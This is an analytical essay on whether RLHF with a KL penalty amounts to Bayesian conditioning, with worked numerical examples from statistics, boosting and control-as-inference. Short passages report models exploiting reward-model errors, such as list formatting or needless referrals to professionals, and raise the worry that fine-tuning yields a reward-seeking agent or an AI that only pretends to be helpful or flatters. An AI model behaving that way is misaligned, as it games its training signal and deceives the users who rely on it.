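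Gauss derived the normal curve for errors from the arithmetic mean, which astronomers already used to combine repeated measurements of one quantity. He asked which error distribution would always make the mean the most probable value of that quantity. The errors around the mean sum to zero, so the slopes of the log density at those errors must also sum to zero. For smooth curves, this is always true only if the slope is proportional to the error, which gives the normal distribution.

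Gauss's argument is close to circular. When there is only one unknown quantity, the mean is the least-squares estimate, so he assumed that least squares was right in the simplest case and concluded that it was right in general. The argument did give astronomers who were unsure how to fit an entire orbit a reason to use least squares, but only if they already trusted the mean.

It also fails the exclusion test, much as the ratio π/π0 does. Suppose three measurements are 10, 11 and 15. Minimising squared errors gives 12, minimising absolute errors gives 11, and minimising fourth powers gives about 12.4. Each answer is the most probable value under some error distribution, which can be constructed by exponentiating the negative of the penalty. The same construction gives nearly any sensible penalty an error distribution that makes it look optimal.

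In 1810 Pierre-Simon Laplace published a version of what is now the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent errors approximately follows the normal curve, almost regardless of how each error is distributed. An error in measuring a star's position is plausibly such a sum, with contributions from the air, the instrument and the observer's eye. This reason to expect normal errors doesn't depend on the mean or least squares, so the reading now passes the independence test.

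The assumption that errors are normal also has consequences that astronomers can check. About one error in 22 should be more than two standard deviations from zero, and about one in 370 more than three. If far more errors are that large, the normal distribution is wrong for those measurements, and a method that gives less weight to outliers will probably do better.

In 1823 Gauss published a second argument for least squares, which did not assume that errors are normally distributed. It assumes that errors average zero, have equal variance σ² and are uncorrelated. The least-squares estimate then has the smallest variance of all estimates that are weighted sums of the measurements and are right on average. With two measurements of one quantity, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a variance of 0.82σ², while least squares weights them equally and gives the minimum, 0.5σ².

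These premises are much weaker, and people can often defend them without knowing the shape of the error curve. But they also support a weaker conclusion, which doesn't cover the median. The median isn't a weighted sum of this kind, and it can be more accurate than the mean when large errors are common. Gauss also conceded that measuring the badness of an error by its square was somewhat arbitrary.

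Least squares ended up well justified, although all of these arguments came after the method. Gauss's first argument gave a weak reason for the right formula, and later arguments gave better reasons for the same formula.

### Boosting

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1996, combines many crude classifiers into a good one. It begins by giving every training example the same weight and fitting a simple classifier, such as a decision tree with a single yes-or-no question (a *stump*). It then raises the weights of the examples the classifier got wrong, fits another classifier to the reweighted examples, and repeats this hundreds of times. Its final prediction is a weighted vote of all the classifiers. AdaBoost was very accurate, and it often didn't overfit even after it had classified every training example correctly.

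Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, redescribed AdaBoost in statistical terms. They showed that it lowers the average of exp(−y × F(x)) one step at a time, where y is the label, coded as +1 or −1, and F(x) is the weighted vote. They also showed that the F with the lowest possible average is half the log odds that y = +1. AdaBoost is therefore approximately a way of fitting logistic regression, a standard statistical model for probabilities. This reading involves a likelihood but no prior, so it isn't Bayesian, but it follows the same pattern, in which a successful algorithm turns out to share its optimum with a known inference problem.

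Friedman and colleagues used the connection to design LogitBoost, which maximises the ordinary likelihood directly. They also proposed a change that often cut computation by a factor of 10 to 50. They thought the mystery about boosting was largely gone.

Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, tested advice that statisticians had drawn from this view. In their main simulation, each example had 20 features, five of which determined the correct label, and 10% of the labels, chosen at random, were wrong. They trained on 200 examples for 1,000 rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times.

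| Advice | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Use stumps if the true rule adds up separate effects of the features | Trees with eight end points had lower error than stumps in 96 of 100 runs |
| Prefer LogitBoost when labels are noisy | LogitBoost had higher error than AdaBoost in 96 of 100 runs |
| Shrink each step to avoid overfitting | Steps a tenth of the size gave higher error in 95 of 100 runs |
| Stop when the exponential loss rises on new data | It rose from the start, although 1,000 rounds gave the best classifier |
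| Read probabilities off the vote | After ten rounds nearly all were above 0.99 or below 0.01, while the true ones were 0.9 or 0.1 |

The errors differed by about three percentage points in the first two rows and two in the third. When Mease and Wyner removed the noise, stumps did better in 81 of 100 runs. This also contradicted statisticians, who had expected noisy data to favour the smaller trees.

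In one of six replies the journal published, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani denied that much of this advice followed from their view. They said they had never held, for example, that noisier problems always call for smaller trees, or that people should use the fitting loss to decide when to stop. But they did defend stumps. When they reran the first experiment with shrunken steps, stumps beat the larger trees "handily", and with 2,000 training examples Mease and Wyner's effect disappeared. They admitted they weren't sure why the larger trees had won without shrinkage. Mease and Wyner answered that the shrunken stumps overfitted and kept their lead only if one stopped before about 600 rounds, a limit nobody would know in advance.

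Other replies challenged the experiments. Kristin Bennett found that the LogitBoost runs had continued until the calculations failed numerically, and that with proper stopping LogitBoost did at least as well as AdaBoost. This removes most of the second row's value as evidence. Bickel and Ritov constructed an example in which AdaBoost got steadily worse after some tens of rounds. Oddly, adding eight irrelevant features fixed this. Bühlmann and Yu argued that the right test was a simulation in which the log odds, not just the labels, came from adding up separate effects. In their version, stumps did better than larger trees. But they had run it only once, and when Mease and Wyner averaged 100 runs, the larger trees again had lower error at 1,000 rounds.

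AdaBoost's inventors, Freund and Schapire, raised the most serious problem for the statistical view. They noted that if F classifies every training example correctly, multiplying it by a large enough constant brings the exponential loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing any classification. A tiny loss therefore shows only that the classifier makes no mistakes on the training data, which is also true of many classifiers that overfit. They argued that understanding AdaBoost requires studying how it lowers the loss. Buja and Stuetzle described a supporting experiment in which Wyner doubled AdaBoost's step size. This provably kept the exponential loss from falling, but on average the classifier performed as well as before.

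That is a clear failure of fidelity, at least for AdaBoost with large trees and many rounds. The redescription identifies what the algorithm minimises, but minimising it seems to have had little to do with the algorithm's success. Friedman and colleagues had remarked in 2000 that AdaBoost resists overfitting "for some reason", which their view didn't explain. Disowning the failed advice doesn't help much either, because a view implies less about the algorithm with each prediction its supporters give up.

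The statistical view did much better as a source of new methods. It led to gradient boosting, which extends the idea to many other losses and kinds of data. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani reported that gradient boosting typically beats both AdaBoost and LogitBoost. Bühlmann and Yu pointed out that the winner of a 2006 prediction contest used LogitBoost with stumps, small steps and early stopping, which is almost exactly the advice Mease and Wyner had criticised. Buja, Mease and Wyner (2008) acknowledged elsewhere that the view had been fruitful, but argued that it had also produced mistaken ideas about why boosting works.

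An engineer in 2000 would have been right to try new methods such as LogitBoost and gradient boosting. Their success is evidence about those algorithms, but it doesn't show that AdaBoost worked because it estimated probabilities.

### "Just-so stories" in psychology

Psychologists have had the same argument about human minds. Many of them model perception, memory and learning as near-optimal Bayesian inference. In a word-learning task, for instance, the data might be sentences a child hears, and one hypothesis might be that "dog" means a certain kind of furry animal.

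Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), objected that researchers can alter the priors, the likelihoods and the utility functions (which state how good or bad each outcome is) until a model fits the data. They concluded that the models are unfalsifiable, and added that Bayesian models rarely predict behaviour better than simpler rivals. They use "just-so story" to mean a mathematical analysis that can "explain almost any behavior as optimal".

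A researcher who chooses the prior or the loss after seeing people's guesses can make those guesses optimal. Suppose people in an experiment consistently guess that lines are shorter than they are. The researcher can give them a prior that favours short lines, and could have chosen one that favours long lines if they had guessed too long. If such a prior seems implausible, the researcher can instead assume a loss that penalises overestimates more than underestimates. Treating π/π0 as the likelihood makes any trained model π a posterior in the same way. To test the Bayesian account, the researcher could fix the inputs first, by measuring the lines people see in daily life and using their distribution as the prior, and then make a prediction about the size of the error that could turn out to be wrong.

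Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and had not compared the Bayesian framework with specific alternatives. The second objection is fair, because other broad frameworks also have adjustable parts. A framework can also be unfalsifiable as a whole while particular models within it make risky predictions.

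They described the aim as *teleological* explanation, which accounts for a behaviour by showing that it is a good solution to some problem. Bowers and Davis replied that a researcher has to assume near-optimal behaviour before starting such an analysis, and that in practice people then treat a successful model as evidence of optimality. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that researchers choose which tasks to study and which model to apply to each, and that selective choices can make the whole approach look more successful than it is. This criticism doesn't depend on any single model being too flexible.

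The Bayesian reading of fine-tuning is better supported than the Bayesian reading of human minds in two respects. Engineers wrote down the objective J(π) and ran a program to increase it, whereas it is a hypothesis that human minds approach an optimum. Engineers can also get the prior directly, by querying the base model for the probability of any answer. The likelihood lacks this kind of support, because no one has observed an event whose probability is proportional to exp(r(y)/β).

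## Treating reward as a log-likelihood

Bayes' rule requires the probability of some observation given each answer, but developers have only a reward, which is a score. Korbak and colleagues took their method for converting the reward into a probability from *control as inference*, which treats choosing good actions as working out probabilities.

### The optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account of this approach. He adds a yes-or-no variable, "optimal", and stipulates its probability:

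p(optimal | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

(Levine has one such variable for every step in a sequence of actions, but one for the whole answer is enough here.)

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this. In the three-answer example, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0. With β = 1, the probability of "optimal" is then 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.095, 0.074 and 0.100, which add up to 0.268. Dividing by that total gives 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, which is the target distribution.

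If someone observed that an answer was optimal, Bayes' rule would give exactly the model that KL-penalised training aims for. But nobody observes optimality, which is a yes-or-no variable defined only by the formula for its probability. The developer assumes that its value is "yes".

Suppose the developer subtracts 5 from every reward instead of 2. The three probabilities fall to 0.007, 0.018 and 0.050, and the overall probability of "optimal" falls from 27% to 1.3%, but the posterior stays the same. If "optimal" were a real event, it would matter which of these figures was right. The name is also misleading, because subtracting 2 makes A count as "optimal" 13.5% of the time even though C is certain to have the highest reward.

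Levine concedes that the formula may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice", but defends it on the grounds that it leads to a natural posterior. He also shows that one can delete the variable and multiply by exp(r(y)/β) directly, and treats the choice between the two versions as a matter of notation. This is a good defence of a mathematical device, but the likelihood fails the independence test because it is chosen for the posterior it produces. It also does badly on the exclusion test, because any reward with an upper limit can be used.

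The same posterior can be divided into prior and likelihood in different ways. Levine assumes a flat prior over actions and notes that any other prior could be included in the reward instead. In the example, a flat prior with rewards of −0.36, −0.61 and −0.30 gives the same posterior as the base model with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Developers have a good reason to keep prior and likelihood separate, because the base model exists before anyone rates its answers, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

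### Why exponentiate?

Exponentiating the reward is only one way to turn it into a likelihood, and the choice greatly affects the posterior. The table shows the posterior for four choices, using the same rewards and β = 1 where it applies. The logistic function is 1/(1 + exp(−r)), which rises from 0 to 1 as r increases.

| Likelihood proportional to | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exp(r) | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
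| Logistic function of r | 0.599 | 0.250 | 0.151 |
| r itself | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 if r is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The most probable answer is C in the first row, A in the second, B or C (tied) in the third, and B in the fourth. All four rows are Bayesian updates of the same base model on the same rewards.

There is a decent argument for the exponential that doesn't mention the KL penalty. Since the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, it seems reasonable to ask that adding a constant to every reward leave the posterior alone. Using the reward itself as the likelihood fails this badly. Adding 1 to each reward changes that row of the table from 0, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5, 0.286 and 0.214. (Some older methods do treat reward this way, and Levine objects that they don't correspond to a well-defined probabilistic model.)

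Now let f(r) be any positive likelihood that depends only on the reward. If shifting the rewards never matters, then for all r and c

f(r + c) / f(r) = f(c) / f(0)

If we write g(r) for f(r)/f(0), this becomes g(r + c) = g(r) × g(c). The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, so f(r) must be proportional to exp(r/β) for some β, which is positive if higher rewards are to count in an answer's favour.

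This partly justifies the likelihood independently of the penalty, because it fixes the likelihood's shape on grounds that a developer might accept without having heard of the penalty. It doesn't fix β, and it assumes that a reward is evidence and that the likelihood depends only on the reward of the answer in question. Someone who compares each answer with a fixed reference answer can use other functions, because a shift doesn't change the difference between the two rewards.

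Researchers often choose a target by trying things out. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) wanted a second model that would find bad outputs so that training could make them rarer. They considered two targets for this model. One multiplied the current model's probabilities by an exponential that grows as reward falls, and the other kept only outputs whose reward was below a threshold. The threshold did worse in limited tests, and they suspect this is because it gives no guidance when none of the sampled outputs falls below it. Being easier to learn is a sensible reason to prefer the exponential, but it doesn't show what the reward is evidence of.

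### A likelihood from comparisons

Reward models come from people's comparisons, so one might try to find the likelihood there. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))]

This is the logistic function of r(y) − r(z). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use it to give "good" a definite meaning. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference. The likelihood is then the Bradley–Terry probability of that preference. To make KL-penalised training aim at the base model conditioned on "good", developers should replace the reward with the logarithm of this probability:

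u(y) = log logistic(r(y) − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. Unlike "optimal", "good" is something people can check, by showing raters the two answers.

The transformation reduces the extra reward for making a good answer slightly better. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that if the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and that a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably either.

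The result depends on the reference, as the three-answer example shows:

| Reward of the reference answer | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the same as A) | 0.599 | 0.250 | 0.151 |
| 2 (the same as C) | 0.446 | 0.287 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.360 | 0.276 | 0.364 |
| Raw reward, no reference | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |

As the reference improves, the posterior approaches the usual target distribution, because the logistic function is almost exactly exponential when its input is very negative. This gives Korbak and colleagues' likelihood a meaning it otherwise lacks. At β = 1, the usual target is roughly the base model conditioned on a person preferring its answer to one far better than anything it writes. But it is odd to want a model conditioned on such an unlikely preference. With a reference reward of 5, A would win 0.7% of comparisons and C 4.7%, so developers would need a lot of data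 to check whether the Bradley–Terry model is accurate in such cases.

Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that the model can realistically beat. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and used them to fine-tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of reward among the base model's answers to the prompt. At every distance from the base model, the transformed reward produced models whose answers beat the base model's more often. These models also relied less on tricks that the reward models score too highly, such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to see a professional.

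The judges in these tests were other language models, not people. Wang and colleagues also give a simpler explanation for the results, which is that the transformation limits how much a very high reward is worth and so discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Any similar cap might help. Still, the choice of reference mattered. When they used a reference reward of 0 for every prompt, the transformation gave worse results than the raw reward. This fits their account, since the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward can differ arbitrarily from one prompt to the next.

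Their rule for combining rewards is more distinctive. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and the answer, the probability that an answer is good in both ways is the product of the two probabilities. The transformed rewards are log-probabilities, so developers should add them. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the transformed rewards favour the first answer because it is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both ways. In the experiments, adding transformed rewards beat a weighted sum of raw rewards, even when the model stayed so close to the base model that it had little chance to exploit errors in the rewards. This is somewhat less surprising given that the test counted an answer as a success only if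 it did well on both properties, which is what the formula is designed to favour.

If Wang and colleagues are right, their argument counts against the standard objective, because conditioning the base model on a person's approval requires transforming the reward first. Most of the training that Korbak and colleagues set out to explain uses the raw reward. Wang and colleagues don't follow the Bayesian reading strictly either. They raise the probability of "good" to a tuned power, which brings back the freedom to choose β. A power of 2 could stand for two independent people who both prefer the answer, but a power of 1.7 has no such simple meaning.

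### Events that people can observe

A pass/fail check gives the clearest example of a likelihood. Suppose a base model writes programs that pass a set of tests 10% of the time. The likelihood of "pass" is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that doesn't, so conditioning on "pass" removes the failing programs and makes each passing one ten times as probable. A developer can sample from this conditional distribution by drawing programs until one passes, which is a form of rejection sampling. The test result is an ordinary observation, so the Bayesian reading doesn't require an invented variable.

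Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give the example of a reward that is 1 if there is a cat in a camera's picture and 0 otherwise. They equate maximising this reward with conditioning on a cat being there. This is nearly right, but it depends on the penalty. With no penalty at all, a model that always produces the same cat picture also gets the highest possible reward. With β = 1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of passing only by e, or 2.72, so the model that passes 10% of its tests would rise to 23%. With β = 0.1 it would rise to 99.96%. The target approaches exact conditioning as β shrinks towards zero. (A reward of minus infinity for failure would give exact conditioning for any β.)

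The Bayesian reading should be strongest on checkable tasks. But developers have often dropped the penalty on these tasks, as Lambert reports, and dropping it also removes the prior.

Human verdicts are less consistent than test results, but a likelihood can be any probability between 0 and 1. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. If the estimates are 10% for A, 30% for B and 90% for C, the rewards are −2.30, −1.20 and −0.11, and with β = 1 the target is 0.318, 0.273 and 0.409. If the estimates are right, this target is exactly the base model conditioned on the property. Where this kind of reward isn't possible, they recommend at least limiting the reward's range, to limit how far the update can move the model.

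There is also a way to get the exponential of the ordinary reward from something people do. Some image generators produce four pictures for each request and let the user choose one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB contains pictures that users of the generator Midjourney chose in this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, asked what a model learns if its training data consist of such choices. They used the *Luce choice model*, which extends Bradley–Terry from two options to any number K. A person who sees answers y1 to yK picks yk with probability

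exp(r(yk)) / [exp(r(y1)) + … + exp(r(yK))]

Suppose the base model generates all K answers independently. The picked answer could have been in any of the K positions, and each is equally likely. So the probability that the picked answer is y equals K times the probability that y is in the first position and the person picks it:

p(y) = π0(y) × E[K exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 answers)]

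where the expectation is over the other answers. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K leaves exp(r(y)) on top. On the bottom, exp(r(y))/K shrinks to nothing as K grows. By the law of large numbers, the rest approaches the average of exp(r) under the base model, which is Z. In the limit,

p(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)) / Z

This is the target distribution for β = 1. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising because the model is retrained only to imitate the picked answers, with no reward or KL penalty in the training objective.

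This is probably the best case for treating reward as a log-likelihood. A person picking answer y from a large batch is an event that can happen, and under the choice model that developers already use to fit rewards, its probability is proportional to exp(r(y)). The exponential comes from that model, so nobody had to choose it to match the penalty.

The batch has to be very large, however. For the three-answer example, the formula gives:

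| Answers in the batch | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.582 | 0.255 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.484 | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| 100 | 0.358 | 0.276 | 0.366 |
| No limit | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |

With four answers, A is still twice as probable as C. In general, picking from a batch of K answers can make an answer at most K times as probable as it was before. Few people would carefully read a hundred answers to one question.

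The derivation also relies on a doubtful feature of the Luce model. In a batch of 100 answers from the base model, about 70 will be A, 20 will be B and 10 will be C. The Luce model gives each copy its own chance of being picked, so A benefits from being common. A person would more likely notice that there are only three different answers and choose among those. If people did this in proportion to exp(r), they would pick A 9% of the time, B 24% and C 67%. The base model's probabilities would have no effect, so the prior would be flat. Long answers are seldom identical, but language models often give many slightly different versions of the same one, so people's choices may fall between these two cases.

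Ferbach and colleagues mainly studied what happens when developers repeat the process. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)) again, so in the large-batch limit t rounds are equivalent to β = 1/t. The model eventually produces only answers with the highest reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports this drift for a generator of small pictures, which produced more and more aeroplanes because they were the most preferred class. It also reports that mixing in a limited amount of real data doesn't protect the model when an adversary tampers with the choices, so the quality of even a real likelihood depends on the people who supply the evidence.

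### What the hypothesis is

Bayes' rule assigns probabilities to hypotheses. In the disease test, the hypotheses are that the patient is ill and that the patient is healthy, and one of them is true whatever the doctor believes. A language model's answer isn't true or false in this way. The base model's probability of 0.7 for A is how often it writes A, and it needn't reflect confidence that A is right.

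When a person picks an answer from a batch, their choice is at least a fact we can be uncertain about. The target distribution gives a 37% chance that they picked C. But this doesn't explain why the trained model should write C 37% of the time. A developer who only wanted high rewards would have it write C every time, so using the posterior as a rule for producing answers needs some further reason.

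Hubinger and colleagues reply to part of this problem by suggesting that a base model may be best understood as a predictor of the world, seen through the "camera" of whatever process puts text on the internet and into a training set. The model treats a prompt as an observation, infers what circumstances probably produced the text, and predicts what comes next. For instance, if a text shows that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model can infer that the treasure was probably already there yesterday. On this view, the base model's probabilities express beliefs about real hypotheses, which concern who wrote a document and what the world was like when they did. Human feedback adds another condition, for example that the text is helpful, and the fine-tuned model writes the text it predicts under that condition.

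Hubinger and colleagues call this the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), and describe it as "plausible, but uncertain". The main alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues high reward and no longer predicts anything. A base model has to predict people who pursue goals, so it presumably contains some machinery for working out how to achieve them. Training might lead the model to use that machinery to choose its own outputs. They think a KL penalty could help prevent this, if Korbak and colleagues' result holds up in practice. The hypothesis is about what training does to a network, so it could be false even though the algebra is correct.

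The Bayesian reading could be true and still leave developers unsure what they have conditioned the model on. Training a model to be helpful might condition it on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about rewarding a model for pictures that people find beautiful. The model might learn about beauty or about one rater's taste, or it might predict what someone who wants that rater's approval would make.

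This is consistent with the proof that given rewards and a given β have only one posterior, because the proof concerns answers to prompts for which every reward is fixed, and developers train on a limited set of prompts. Suppose the base model treats a text as the work of either a careful expert or a flatterer, and raters approve of 90% of what each would write in reply to the training prompts. Their approval then doesn't change the odds between the two. But the expert and the flatterer would reply quite differently to a new prompt in which the user is badly wrong about something. Developers can therefore calculate π* for the training prompts without learning which of these replies they will get.

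### Luck and ignorance

Conditioning on "optimal" also causes problems when results depend on luck. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 2 or a lottery ticket that pays 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise pays nothing. With β = 1 and a flat prior, the certain reward gets a weight of exp(2), or 7.4. The ticket gets the average of exp(r) over its two outcomes, which is 0.01 × exp(10) + 0.99 × 1, or 221. Exact conditioning therefore favours the ticket by 30 to 1, although its expected reward is only 0.1. The inference is valid, because an optimal outcome probably means the agent chose the ticket and won, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether to buy one.

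Levine discusses this flaw and fixes it by holding the odds of each outcome constant, so that inference can change only the agent's actions. Each option is then weighted by the exponential of its *expected* reward, which gives 7.4 for the certain reward and 1.1 for the ticket. The resulting behaviour is the closest approximation to the exact posterior among those that leave the lottery's odds unchanged. The problem arises for a language model that uses tools or holds a long conversation, but not for one that writes a single answer, because adding a given word to a text always has the same result.

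O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the standard framework leaves out the uncertainty a Bayesian should care about most. A reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't fully know its environment and has to find out which actions are good by trying them. They point out that the "posterior" over actions generally has little to do with the agent's actual probability that an action is best.

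Their example has one action with a reward of 1, one whose reward is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and any number of others with rewards slightly below 1. Each action's reward never changes and the agent can choose many times, so it should try the unknown action once. If the reward is −2, the agent loses 3 compared with choosing the safe action, and it never needs to try the unknown action again. This happens half the time, so the expected loss is 1.5.

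The standard framework instead uses the unknown action's expected reward, which is 0. With ten actions and β = 1, the agent picks the unknown action with a probability of about 4%, although there is a 50% chance that it is the best. The agent takes longer to try it when there are more actions, so the expected loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best, has an expected loss of 2 however many actions there are.

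O'Donoghue and colleagues also propose a fix, K-learning, which averages exp(r) over the agent's uncertainty before choosing. The unknown action then gets a weight of 3.76, the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), while the others get at most 2.72. This is the same average that made the lottery ticket look attractive. Averaging this way is harmful when the uncertainty is luck, because buying one ticket doesn't make the next more likely to win. It is useful when the agent can learn something that improves all its later choices. They grant that algorithms from the standard framework perform very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, and that the probabilities can serve as "dummy variables" in a proof, but they object that words like "posterior" and "optimality" suggest more than this.

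Fine-tuning mostly avoids the problem in its original form, because developers can use the reward model to score any answer. They are still uncertain, however, about what people want. A reward model is estimated from limited data, but the usual likelihood treats its scores as known.

Suppose that C's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so its expected value is still 2. If we take the optimality variable literally, the rules of probability require us to average exp(r) over the two cases. C's weight then rises from 7.4 to 27.8, and its probability under the target rises from 0.373 to 0.691, only because its reward is uncertain. With Wang and colleagues' likelihood and A as the reference, the same uncertainty lowers C's probability from 0.151 to 0.130. Developers adopted the penalty partly because reward models make mistakes about unusual answers, so a target that raises the probability of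 answers with uncertain rewards is the opposite of what they wanted.

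## Updating on a loss when there is no likelihood

We may not need to find an event whose probability is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Some statisticians argue that people can update rationally without a likelihood if they can assign each hypothesis a loss, a number that measures how badly it fits the evidence. Their rule multiplies the prior by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive constant that sets how much the loss counts, and rescales the result to sum to one. Statisticians call this *generalised Bayes* and the resulting distribution a *Gibbs posterior*.

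If the loss is the negative of the reward and η is 1/β, the Gibbs posterior equals the target distribution π*. This is probably the strongest defence of exponentiating the reward, because it doesn't require anyone to observe that an answer is "optimal".

### Two batches of evidence

Suppose an economist wants to know the median income in a town. Bayes' rule requires a model of the whole distribution of incomes, although the economist cares about only one number. A loss is easier to supply, because the median is the value θ with the smallest average distance |θ − x| from the incomes x. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) argue in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* that someone with prior beliefs about θ who then learns something about it has to update somehow, so there must be a rule for combining a prior with a loss.

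One requirement for a rule that updates beliefs using a loss is *coherence*, which means that updating on one batch of data and then on another must give the same posterior as updating on both at once, with the losses added together. Most rules fail this requirement. Suppose, for example, that a rule multiplies each probability by 1/(1 + loss) and then normalizes, and that two equally probable hypotheses have losses of 0 and 1 on each of two batches. Updating on the batches in turn halves the second hypothesis's odds twice, so the first hypothesis is favored 4 to 1. Updating on them together uses losses of 0 and 2, so the first is favored only 3 to 1.

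In general, if the rule multiplies by a function f of the loss, then f(a) × f(b) must equal f(a + b), apart from a constant that the rescaling removes. As in the argument about shifting the rewards, only exponentials satisfy this, so the multiplier must be exp(−η × loss).

Bissiri and colleagues prove a more general result, which doesn't assume that the rule multiplies anything. They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision, in which the analyst picks the distribution q that minimises

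η × (expected loss under q) + divergence of q from the prior

"A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions" allows a wide family of divergences and shows that only KL(q, prior) is coherent, meaning that updating in stages gives the same result as updating all at once. The best q is then the Gibbs posterior. The reversed penalty, KL(π0, π), is not coherent. In the three-answer example with β = 1, it gives C a probability of 51% if developers train in one stage, but 46% if they train in two, with half the reward in each and the first stage's model as the base for the second. The usual penalty, KL(π, π0), gives C 37% either way.

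Coherence is convenient for fine-tuning because the target is the same whether developers train for helpfulness and then for harmlessness (using the first model as the new base), reverse the order, or add the two rewards together.

The rule also handles information that has no probability model. If an expert says that an angle is close to 0°, we can easily write down a loss that grows with the square of the angle, even though it is hard to say how probable that remark was for each possible angle. A reward model's scores are arguably information of this kind.

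In a larger example, Bissiri and colleagues grouped 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. The loss was the squared distance of each vote share from its group's average. The best-supported answer had three groups of states and three periods, with considerable doubt about whether Virginia and North Carolina belonged together. An advantage over ordinary Bayes is that they could measure this doubt without a model of how the votes arose. But how much doubt there is depends on η, and two similar ways of setting it gave 0.0036 and 0.0012. Tripling η cubes the odds, so data that favour one grouping by 10 to 1 at the lower value favour it by 1,000 to 1 at the higher.

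Bissiri and colleagues call the result "a valid update of beliefs". Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, also recommend Gibbs posteriors, but they don't find coherence a compelling reason to use them. Every positive η gives a coherent update, so coherence doesn't determine which η is right. Martin and Syring think a Gibbs posterior is useful only if the conclusions people draw from it are reliable over repeated use.

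### When a loss is a likelihood

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish two things that statisticians call posteriors. A *belief posterior* is a conditional belief that follows from a joint probability model of the hypotheses and the data, such as the 27% chance of illness after a positive test. A *decision posterior* is a randomised rule for choosing among options, which someone picks by weighing its expected loss against its distance from a default rule.

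Their first theorem states when a Gibbs posterior is also a belief posterior. There must be a likelihood p(x | θ) such that

loss(θ; x) = −(1/η) × log p(x | θ) + c(x)

where c(x) depends on the data x but not on the hypothesis θ. The proof is short. For any given data, exp(−η × loss) has to be proportional to the likelihood, and the constant of proportionality can't vary between hypotheses, or it would change the posterior.

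This is restrictive because a likelihood must sum to one over all possible data under every hypothesis. McAlinn and Takanashi turn this into a check. If the sum of exp(−η × loss) over all possible data is the same for every hypothesis, dividing by that sum gives a proper likelihood. The economist's loss passes this check. With η = 1, the total of exp(−|θ − x|) is 2 for any θ, and the likelihood is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the median.

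Suppose measurements y follow a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation σ, and the loss is the sum of y²/(2σ²). This loss fails as a negative log-likelihood because, with η = 1, the integral of exp(−η × loss) over one measurement is σ√(2π), which grows with σ. The true negative log-likelihood of n measurements contains an extra term, n log σ, that the loss leaves out.

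The missing term can reverse which value of σ is favoured. Suppose σ is either 1 or 10, with equal prior probability, and ten measurements all come out as 1 or −1. The Gibbs posterior favours σ = 10 by 141 to 1, whereas the normal likelihood favours σ = 1 by about 71 million to 1.

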